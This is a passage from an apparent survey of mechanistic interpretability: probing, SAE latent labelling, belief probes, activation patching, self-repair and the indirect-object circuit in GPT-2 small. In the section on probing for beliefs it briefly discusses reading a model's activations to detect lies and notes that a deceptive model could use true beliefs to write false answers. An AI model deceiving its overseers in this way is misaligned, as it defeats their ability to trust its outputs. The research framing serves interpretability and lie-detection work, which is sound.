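where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before one sees the activation and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so H(Z) minus that loss is a lower bound on the information. If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

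Many things carry information without representing anything. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but we would not conclude that the pond represents it.

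A probe can easily find information in a transformer that the network doesn't use. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information from an early layer can remain there whether or not a later layer uses it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the subject is plural, and the second is 1 if the sentence mentions an animal. The rest of the network computes five times the first plus zero times the second. A probe can read both properties perfectly, but changing the second number never changes the output.

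In natural language processing, Ravichander and colleagues asked in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) whether a probe's accuracy entails that the property matters to the task. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues went beyond probing. They altered the activations with a linear projection and compared the effect with a baseline. Harding recommends comparing such an intervention with random changes of the same size, because almost any disturbance will also affect information about other properties.

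Her own test for use requires an intervention that makes the property harder to read and leaves everything else alone. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so she treats successful probes as stand-ins for the ways they might. The intervention has to make all of these probes less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give almost the same answers as before. The output must then get worse in the way one would expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it relies on grammatical number, removing that information should bring both figures towards 50%. If the model now prefers "was" 99% of the time, the intervention has changed something, but there is no sign that it was number.

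The requirement to leave everything else unchanged is hard to meet because the same activations carry information about many properties, and no experimenter can list them all. Iterative null-space projection, a common method, repeatedly trains linear probes and removes the directions they rely on. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that this method cannot distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from other content confounded with it.

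Unlike mere information, a representation can be false. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) defines information as whatever one can learn from the causal history of an event or object, and information in this sense is always true. In Harding's hypothetical example, the language model BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could shift an activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability to "grammatical", the original activation had misrepresented the word.

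*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three conditions to a small network that compares pairs of items. In one case the network treats two different items as the same and then gives the wrong label, and this misrepresentation plausibly helps explain the mistake.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to information and use but drops misrepresentation, because it holds that representing or misrepresenting something does not by itself explain success or failure. It also argues that a general account should not make representation relative to a task, as Harding does. Researchers who label features still have a practical reason to allow for error. If the content is simply whatever makes the vehicle active, the vehicle can never misrepresent, and no observation could count against the label.

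### Structural correspondence

Harding's tests start from correlation. Other philosophers hold that representation rests on structural correspondence, where relations among internal states preserve a pattern of relations among things in the world. Nicholas Shea, whose work Harding draws on, accepts either correlation or correspondence as a basis for representation, as long as the system can exploit it to perform some task.

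The standard example comes from the rat's hippocampus, where place cells fire when the animal is at particular locations. Cells for adjacent locations tend to have strong excitatory connections to each other, so the connections match the layout of the locations. In several models of route planning, the animal runs this network "offline" to find the shortest way to a goal. If those models are right, this correspondence helps explain why the rat reaches the goal.

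Researchers have found correspondences in language models too. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared activations for colour words with the colours' positions in a standard three-dimensional colour space. The match was modest but statistically significant. He also describes Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that activity along certain dimensions followed the order of historical events.

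Williams warns that correspondences are easy to find. One can pair any seven internal states with the days of the week, in any order, and then define a relation that holds between two states exactly when their days are adjacent. A match is more impressive if the relation is a natural one, such as distance in activation space, but it may still be a coincidence or a by-product of some other match. For example, words for similar colours might have similar activations because people use them in similar sentences, and the model might rely only on the similarity of the sentences.

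For this reason, most philosophers who defend such accounts also require the system to use the correspondence, so that it succeeds at the task because the correspondence is accurate. The circle of weekdays in GPT-2 would then represent the week only if the model used positions on the circle, for example to work out which day comes two days after Saturday.

Models trained only on text raise a further difficulty, because it is hard to see which of their tasks could depend on colours rather than just on words for colours. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 by imagining an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the replies, but has no way to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts. Williams nevertheless considers it a live empirical possibility that text-only models represent the world.

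### How a latent gets its label

A large SAE has too many latents to test each one as Harding proposes, so researchers have language models label them. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, quote a typical procedure from a 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The researchers collect passages on which a latent fires and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other passages. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

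The score therefore measures how well a description predicts the latent's activity on the test passages. The procedure does not test what later layers do with the latent, so a high score is evidence about what information the latent carries, not about whether the network uses it. The score also depends on how the researchers choose the passages. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages concern coffee, and a latent fires on 60 passages, 54 of which concern coffee.

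| | About coffee | Not about coffee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Latent is silent | 46 | 9,894 | 9,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The latent's precision, the share of its firings that occur on coffee passages, is 54/60, or 90%. Its sensitivity, the share of coffee passages on which it fires, is 54/100, or 54%. The name "the coffee feature" is therefore only partly justified. If the latent fires, the passage is very probably about coffee, but if it doesn't fire, the probability that the passage is about coffee falls only from 1% to about 0.5%.

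Over all 10,000 passages, the correlation between the latent firing and the passage being about coffee is about 0.69, which might make a researcher cautious. But suppose the researcher tests only 30 passages on which the latent fires and 30 random ones on which it doesn't. Fewer than one in 200 of the silent passages is about coffee, so the sample will probably include none of the 46 coffee passages that the latent missed. A model that predicts the latent fires whenever a passage is about coffee would be right about 95% of the time on this sample.

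### Latents that miss, and labels that mislead

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such misses directly. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity was the share of the new passages on which it fired. They never used a written description of the latent, so a poor description could not lower the result.

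Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested did well. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. To check whether the passages were the problem, they showed human judges 62 that had failed to activate their latent. The judges rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate their latent.

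The 82 latents are only about 6% of the high-scoring group, but the test is lenient. The new passages imitate those that already activate the latent, so a latent that responds to "espresso" and never to other coffee terms could still score well. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude rare latents and those that stopped firing on shortened passages, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled. They found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of SAE, and they count absorption as one cause of poor sensitivity.

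Ronge and colleagues examined individual latents in Llama 3.1 8B, using published SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. One latent in layer 18 is labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", and the label largely fits. The latent fires on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fires more strongly the more closely a sentence relates to coffee. When they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. But in their English sample, the latent did not respond to "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema".

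A latent in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" fired on the token "coff", and therefore also on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues then gave the model an unfinished sentence about a funeral at which five people "lowered the". Normally the model went on to write about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the latent, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

Whether this latent makes a mistake at the funeral depends on the content we assign to it. If it represents coffee, it misrepresents the scene, but if it represents the token "coff", it is working correctly and the label is wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* uses the name "the problem of error" for the general difficulty of separating the causes that produce a correct representation from those that produce an incorrect one. In this case, the intervention favours the second reading. If the latent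 had been signalling coffee by mistake, suppressing it should have left the word "coffin" in place or improved the text. Instead, the model could no longer use that word, which contains the token.

Ronge and colleagues found similar cases. A latent labelled as being about Morocco also fires on other words containing "mor", and one labelled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences fires on photographic exposure. They chose these examples by hand and did not estimate how common such labels are. Their results show that a latent can have a consistent effect on the output even when its label names the wrong content.

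### Probing for beliefs

Saying that a model believes something commits researchers to more than saying that it represents coffee. The content of a belief is a whole proposition, such as that Paris is in France, and the model has to treat that proposition as true. Researchers care about this partly because they want to detect lies. Lying is usually defined as asserting something one does not believe, so a lie detector that reads a model's activations has to find the model's beliefs first.

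In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, and they called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. In 2022 Burns and colleagues had used coherence instead of truth labels. Their method looks for something in the activations that behaves like a consistent set of beliefs, for instance by giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one.

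Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) recounts their tests of both methods. Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently picked up something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences.

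The method of Burns and colleagues also proved fragile, and Levinstein and Herrmann attribute this to how little coherence requires. For example, "most Westerners believe this" follows much the same logical rules as "this is true". The negation rule, p(S) + p(not S) = 1, requires even less. It still holds when we replace every p with 1 − p, so it cannot by itself distinguish truth from falsehood.

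Adding negated sentences to the data removes one confound, but others are harder to remove. A probe needs training examples whose truth is beyond dispute, and nearly all such statements are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so the probe may learn one of those properties instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also objected that a state that carries information about truth is not a belief unless the system uses it.

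Marks and Tegmark responded to both criticisms with new datasets and with interventions. They asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, changed the activation along a candidate truth direction to resemble that of a false statement, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" with those from an unaltered run. If such changes systematically make the answers worse, the model was using the direction. This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy, but it comes from a task in which researchers ask the model directly about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test, in which a model advises someone going out in the rain. If researchers change the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should become more likely to recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella.

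They propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, all of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: what we decode should be mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the representation should respect logic and probability, and should not change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
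- *Use*: the model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it decides what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy and use conditions correspond to Harding's information and use conditions. They argue that a separate condition for misrepresentation would be redundant, because anything that represents truth can assign a sentence the wrong truth value. Their coherence and uniformity conditions have no counterpart in Harding's account of linguistic properties.

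Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. If a model tracked truth in many separate ways, we would have some reason to say that it has beliefs, but there would be no single place to read them. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence that current models work this way. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. One of their hypotheses is that models represent the truth of different kinds of statements without a unified truth feature.

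Some critics, including Murray Shanahan, reject the search altogether, arguing that a bare language model does not really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was optimised for with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans still track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce.

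Use is the hardest of their criteria to test. If a researcher edits a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should start to prefer "is" to "are", and that prediction is easy to check. There may be no such prediction for a belief, because its effect on the output also depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would write different things.

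## The claim that a component causes a behaviour and has a role in it

To show that a network uses a representation, researchers change the representation and observe the output. This is causal evidence, but how much it supports depends on what they changed, what they put in its place and what they measured. Millière and Buckner, following the philosopher James Woodward, define causation in terms of such changes. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables in the system stay fixed. Networks suit this definition because a researcher can set any activation to any value and run the same input again. But changing one component normally alters later ones too, so the other variables stay fixed only if the researcher holds them fixed.

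### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of causal question. Associational questions are about whether two things occur together, and interventional questions are about whether changing one thing changes another. Counterfactual questions are about whether the outcome of a single past case would have been different if something earlier had been different. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to interpretability in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* and stress that evidence of one kind does not support a claim of the next kind.

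In one hypothetical example, a linear probe on layer 12 of a model classifies new texts as positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Like other probing results, this is associational evidence. The researcher can say that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that the model computes sentiment there or uses it.

To get interventional evidence, the researcher could run the model on many positive reviews, each time replacing the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction with its value from a negative review. Suppose the model's average probability of continuing with praise falls from 80% to 50%. The researcher can then say that this intervention makes praise less likely on reviews like these. The effect may still vary widely between reviews, since the average would also fall by 30 points if the probability fell by 60 points on half of them and stayed the same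 on the rest.

A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in one particular case. For example, the model continued the review "The plot dragged, but I loved every minute" with praise, and the claim might be that it would not have done so if the sentiment component had been negative. Pearl's procedure for evaluating such claims has three steps: inferring the background conditions of the actual case, making the change, and working out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching performs only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in the field are really interventional claims in stronger language.

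This seems too strict for claims about the activations themselves. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat a network as a causal model in which the input is the background condition and fixed functions determine everything else. If so, researchers can answer the counterfactual question directly by running the same review again with one activation changed. The objection is stronger when the claim is about sentiment. "If the model had represented the review as negative" does not specify which activations should change, or whether the topic and style should stay the same.

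### How often claims exceed their evidence

Joshi and colleagues compare what three kinds of paper tend to claim with what their methods support. Papers on SAEs claim to have found the model's concepts, but their evidence is that a sparse dictionary reconstructs the activations. Papers that label latents claim that a latent stands for the concept in its label, but their evidence is that the label predicts when the latent fires. Both kinds of evidence are associational. Circuit papers report interventions, which can show that ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts. But calling it "the circuit" implies that no other set of components would have passed the same test, and researchers usually haven't checked this.

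Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how common such gaps are. Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, rated each claim's method and wording separately on Pearl's three levels. The wording was at a higher level than the method for 53.5% of the claims. Most of these gaps were one level, typically a patching result described with a verb such as "performs". Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of gaps, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%.

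These figures are rough. When seven language models classified the same claims, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% depending on the model. The result also depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. The coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, so a paper that trains a probe and writes "encodes" has a gap of two levels. But the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors lists "X encodes Y" as an associational claim, and by that standard the same paper has no gap. They present the result as a sign that the field has not settled its vocabulary, which is all the study can support, and warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

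### What ablation, patching and steering measure

Ablation measures how the output changes when a component's normal contribution is missing. Patching measures how much of the difference between two prompts a component carries. In steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. If adding v makes a model more polite, the researcher can use v to control politeness. Joshi and colleagues point out that this does not show that the model uses v when it is polite without steering, since v may mix several concepts or affect the output by an unusual route.

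The result of ablation or patching depends on the value that replaces the component's output. Suppose an attention head adds 6 to the logit of the right answer on the current prompt, 5 on average over a reference set, and 4 on another prompt. Replacing its output with zero lowers the logit by 6, replacing it with the average lowers it by 1, and replacing it with the value from the other prompt lowers it by 2. All three numbers are correct, but only the first measures the head's whole contribution on the current prompt. The other two measure how much that contribution exceeds the reference average and the contribution on the other prompt.

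Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer to replace a component's activations with values from other inputs. They cite the argument that zeros and averages can take a network too far from any activation it could have, so the output may reflect damage rather than the loss of particular information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mostly agree, and add that a second prompt lets the researcher choose what to vary. To find where a model processes the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can patch in activations from "The Louvre is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence would instead show where the model tracks which language is being used.

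The same choice of prompts also hides components that respond to what the two prompts have in common. If a researcher patches between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", a component that makes the model answer with the name of a country does the same thing in both runs, so patching it has no effect. The researcher would be wrong to conclude that the component does nothing.

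An older method corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the token vectors and then restores activations one at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the method is very sensitive to the amount of noise. If the noise is only slightly weaker than in the study that introduced the method, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore.

### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

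Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. In noising, the researcher copies activations from a broken run, where the model does not produce the behaviour, into a working run to see what destroys the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher copies activations from the working run into the broken one to see what restores it. The two can give different results, as a case with just two components shows.

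Suppose components A and B are both on in the working run and both off in the broken run, and the output depends only on them.

| | Either is enough (A OR B) | Both are needed (A AND B) |
|---|---|---|
| Working run, A removed | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails |
| Working run, both removed | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |
| Broken run, A restored | Behaviour returns | Behaviour stays broken |
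| Broken run, both restored | Behaviour returns | Behaviour returns |

A researcher who removes components one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither A nor B matters in the OR case, and one who restores them one at a time would make the same mistake in the AND case. Removing or restoring both together gives the right answer, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

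Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Necessity and sufficiency are both relative to the rest of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron as sufficient, because its activation in the working run already reflects everything the earlier parts did. The neuron still depends on those parts to produce the answer.

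The OR case is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, where an effect has two causes and either would have been enough. If two stones hit a window together, the window would have broken without the first stone, but we would not say that the first stone did nothing. In preemption, a related case, the second cause acts only if the first is missing, as when someone holds back a stone after seeing another hit the window. Removing one component from a working run gives the same result in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether B is already contributing in the intact network.

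### Networks that compensate

Wang and colleagues found a reserve group of heads in GPT-2 small that moves the name when the Name Mover Heads are missing, which is close to preemption. McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. One was the layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the model's preferred answer. The other was how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with values from other prompts.

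McGrath and colleagues found that, on most prompts and in most layers, ablating a layer had a smaller effect than the layer's direct effect, and the two measures were only weakly correlated. Ablation should have the larger effect, since it removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Compensation by later layers helps explain the result. When they measured every layer's direct effect again after an ablation, the contribution of a single later attention layer increased greatly while the other attention layers hardly changed, though they admit their examples are largely anecdotal. They called this the Hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in their study was about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation might reveal only 30% of what a layer contributes.

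Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in ordinary text and with single heads instead of whole layers. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is missing and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In Pythia-1B, they ablated every head in turn over a million tokens of its training data. Many heads, especially in later layers, showed some self-repair on average, and the pattern held in other models.

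On individual tokens, however, self-repair ranged from almost none to more than the original effect, in which case the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, those effects had no clear relation to the results of ablation. Researchers therefore cannot correct for self-repair by multiplying their ablation results by a constant.

Self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, with no attention heads or MLPs after them. The cause is LayerNorm, the rescaling step that most accounts of the transformer leave out. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number S′, and everything else in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive, for a head in the last layer,

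Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the rescaling hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair.

The replacement value matters here too. One head in Pythia-160M was tested on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The rescaling amplified the rest of the stream 91% of the time when the head's output was replaced with values from other text, 99% of the time with averages, and every time with zeros. For another head, replacing its output with zero sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the original output had also been raising it.

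Part of what looks like repair may be the loss of a correction that the network normally makes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens and with no ablation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers partly cancelled each other. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, and −0.4 for some pairs. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, even −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from what independent random vectors give. Under a stricter comparison that accounts for what each layer usually outputs, a typical case is about three standard deviations from chance. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it.

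Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit and the next layer subtracts 0.3 in response. If we ablate the first layer, the correction also disappears, so the logit falls by only 0.7. Rushing and Nanda's formula then gives a self-repair of 0.3, although no component has taken over the ablated layer's function. McGrath and colleagues saw this pattern in their model, where later MLPs counteracted an attention layer less after it was ablated. The pattern cannot fully explain self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent correction between adjacent layers in GPT-2, the model in which Wang and colleagues found their reserve heads.

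### Patching a direction that the network does not use

Compensation can make an important component look unimportant. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described the opposite error, in which patching a direction makes an irrelevant component look important. They called it an interpretability illusion.

Suppose a component's activation is h = (a, b), where a is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. Later layers read only b, which is 0 on every ordinary input, so the component plays no part in how the network handles sentiment. Patching a alone changes nothing because no later layer reads it, and patching b alone changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs.

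Now take the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which combines the two. To patch along v, we replace the part of h that lies along v with the corresponding part from the other run:

h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

Let h = (1, 0) come from a positive review and h′ = (−1, 0) from a negative one. Then v·h′ − v·h = −√2, and h_new = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1). The value of b has gone from 0 to −1, so the output changes in a way that is consistent with the other review's sentiment. The direction passes the usual test only because it combines a, which carries the sentiment, with b, which affects the output but which the network never uses to convey sentiment.

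The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, because such a search will find combinations like v if they exist. Makelov and colleagues reported cases in factual recall and in the name task that Wang and colleagues had studied. They also showed a case in the name task where patching a direction worked as intended, and they did not conclude that the method is always misleading. Their remedy was to split the direction into a part that has no effect on later layers and a part that can affect them, and to patch only the second part. In the example, the second part is b, and patching it alone has no effect.

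In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had helped develop a widely used method for finding such directions, argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers some explanations that most people would consider correct. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had seen in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their directions. These objections don't change the arithmetic above, so it is worth checking whether a patched activation, like (0, −1) here, ever occurs on ordinary inputs.

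### From causal relevance to a role

Even a sound intervention may show only that a component is causally relevant. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, the particular operation a component performs, and note that one intervention effect can fit several accounts of the role. They advise researchers to state the operation first and then derive predictions from it, including which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay roughly the same.

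Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case in which ordinary patching cannot determine the role of a component B. Another component, A, might affect the output only through B, which passes on A's information. Alternatively, A might affect the output directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens its signal. Patching either component changes the output in both cases, but path patching can tell them apart because A has a direct path to the output only in the second.

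Researchers often call a component's role its function. Philosophers have two main accounts of function. In one of them, Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. For example, the heart's function is to pump, because pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood. On this account, a part has a function only relative to a capacity that the investigator has chosen to explain. In most research on circuits, the researcher likewise chooses a behaviour and then asks what each component contributes to it.

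The other account defines a part's function by its history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. Ruth Millikan developed a version in the 1980s in which a trait's function is what earlier copies of it did that explains why they were reproduced. This account makes it easy to say that a part is malfunctioning. A deformed heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, since hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped. The account also explains why making a thumping noise is not a heart's function, even though a doctor may find the noise useful.

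The choice between these accounts affects claims about representation, because a representation in the strict sense is defined by its function. If functions come from history, a latent can misrepresent by failing to do what training shaped the underlying activations to do. If they come from present contributions, the researcher has to specify the task before we can say anything has gone wrong.

It is less clear whether training counts as selection. Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error, so a head may well have its present weights because of what those weights do. That is close to Wright's formula. Millikan's version fits less well, because training usually adjusts one network, with no population of heads that copy themselves. One could reply that selection requires only that useful arrangements persist and others do not, and that reproduction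 is just one way this can happen.

Even if training is a kind of selection, it did not necessarily select for everything we find in a network. Training changes all the weights at once, and some effects will be by-products of others. Evidence about function in the historical sense therefore has to come partly from the training process. Patrawala and colleagues provide some for their correction effect, which in OLMo 7B had not appeared after 5% of training, began to appear by 21%, and grew stronger afterwards. This shows that training produced the effect, but not which of its consequences, if any, made it persist.

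The two accounts can disagree about self-repair. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network as it learns, so it never had a missing layer during training. Training therefore could not have favoured the later attention layer's response for compensating for missing layers. So repair is not that layer's function on the historical account, however well the layer does it, but it can be on Cummins's account if we want to explain how the network copes with damage.

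### The copy-suppression head

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small was one of the two heads that made the right name less likely. Judged only by that task, its role is to interfere. Callum McDougall and colleagues studied the same head on ordinary web text in 2023 and proposed a more general role, which they called copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a token that appears earlier in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit.

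Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the network may predict "love" because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 would then make "love" less likely, which leaves more probability for "war". Language models often copy recent words too readily, so suppressing some of these predictions improves their accuracy overall. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, copying is correct, so the same suppression makes the right answer less likely.

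The claim that the head suppresses copying specifies its role as well as its relevance, so it makes predictions that simple ablation would not test. The head should attend most to earlier tokens that the network is already predicting, and its weights should turn attention to a token into a lower logit for that token. McDougall and colleagues found support for both predictions in the weights and the activations. They also replaced the head's output with a restricted version that could only suppress copying. This version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, a strong result for a single description over such varied text. The remaining 23% is still unexplained.

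The role also explains some self-repair. When researchers ablate a Name Mover Head that comes before head 10.7, the network predicts "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 suppresses that prediction less. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a partial explanation of the backup behaviour in the name task. A researcher who knew only that head 10.7 helped after an ablation might have called it a backup head, but it performs the same operation with or without the ablation.

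### Roles without a fixed direction

Head 10.7 can lower the logit of "love" on one prompt and "Mary" on another, so its effect on the output depends on the text even though its role stays the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same is true of SAE latents. This matters for steering, which usually relies on the assumption that strengthening a latent pushes the output in roughly the same direction each time.

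They borrowed the distinction between values and pointers from programming. A value-like latent is tied to fixed information, such as facts about Paris, and one might expect it to have similar effects wherever Paris is relevant. A pointer-like latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. In one of their tasks, the model sees a list of random words in which a short sequence occurs twice, and must output the word that followed its first occurrence. A latent that helps with this would favour "enlarged" on one prompt and some unrelated word on the next.

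The experiments used three types of SAE with about 65,000 latents each, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For every prompt on which a latent was active, Hoang and colleagues ran the rest of the model twice, once from the SAE's full reconstruction and once from the reconstruction without that latent, and recorded the difference in all the logits. Because both runs started from the reconstruction, the SAE's general errors did not count as effects of the latent. They then examined whether each latent's logit changes pointed the same way across prompts.

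They rarely did in any of the three types of SAE. Latents tied to facts about cities and countries had organised effects more often, but these usually spread over several directions in logit space. The effects of pointer-like latents were mostly diffuse. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a latent can be interpretable and causally relevant without giving researchers a stable direction for steering.

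We should expect no single vector to summarise the effect of removing a copying latent. Suppose removing it lowers the logit of the right answer by 1 and leaves all others alone, and that 1,000 prompts have 1,000 different answers. The 1,000 changes are all at right angles to one another, and each answer's logit falls by only 0.001 when averaged over the prompts. The description "supports copying the word that came next last time" still captures the latent's effect exactly.

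The comparison between the two groups is less secure than the general result. Each SAE supplied only four or five latents for the copying task, but between 2,828 and 12,900 for the factual task. Hoang and colleagues also chose the factual latents by whether swapping them changed the model's answer, but identified candidates for the pointer-like group by their activity on prompts that the model answered correctly. Some latents in the pointer-like group may have been active without having much effect, which would also make the group's effects look diffuse.

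Patrawala and colleagues suggest another reason steering is difficult. If the next layer partly removes what a layer adds, a steering vector may need to be very strong for enough of it to remain. A latent's effect would then depend on how later layers process it as well as on the prompt, so a full account of its role has to include the components that read it.

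## The claim that components form a circuit

Researchers who propose a circuit to explain a whole behaviour claim that its components causally affect that behaviour. They also claim that specific components pass information to specific others, and that the network can produce the behaviour without its other parts.

Both assertions are easier to state if we treat the network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output from the residual stream. A circuit C is a subgraph of the full model M. To run a circuit on its own, researchers feed the model an ordinary prompt x and replace the activations outside the circuit with averages or with values from other prompts. The resulting output is C(x).

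### The indirect-object circuit, traced from the output

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. As far as they knew, their work was the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. The circuit includes 18% of the model's heads, but they give the figure as 1.1% because they count each head separately at each token position.

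The table shows what the seven classes of heads do in the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class of heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | "went" | the first "John" | information that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token | the second "John" | the first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
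| Induction | the second "John" | "went" | the same position, found by another route |
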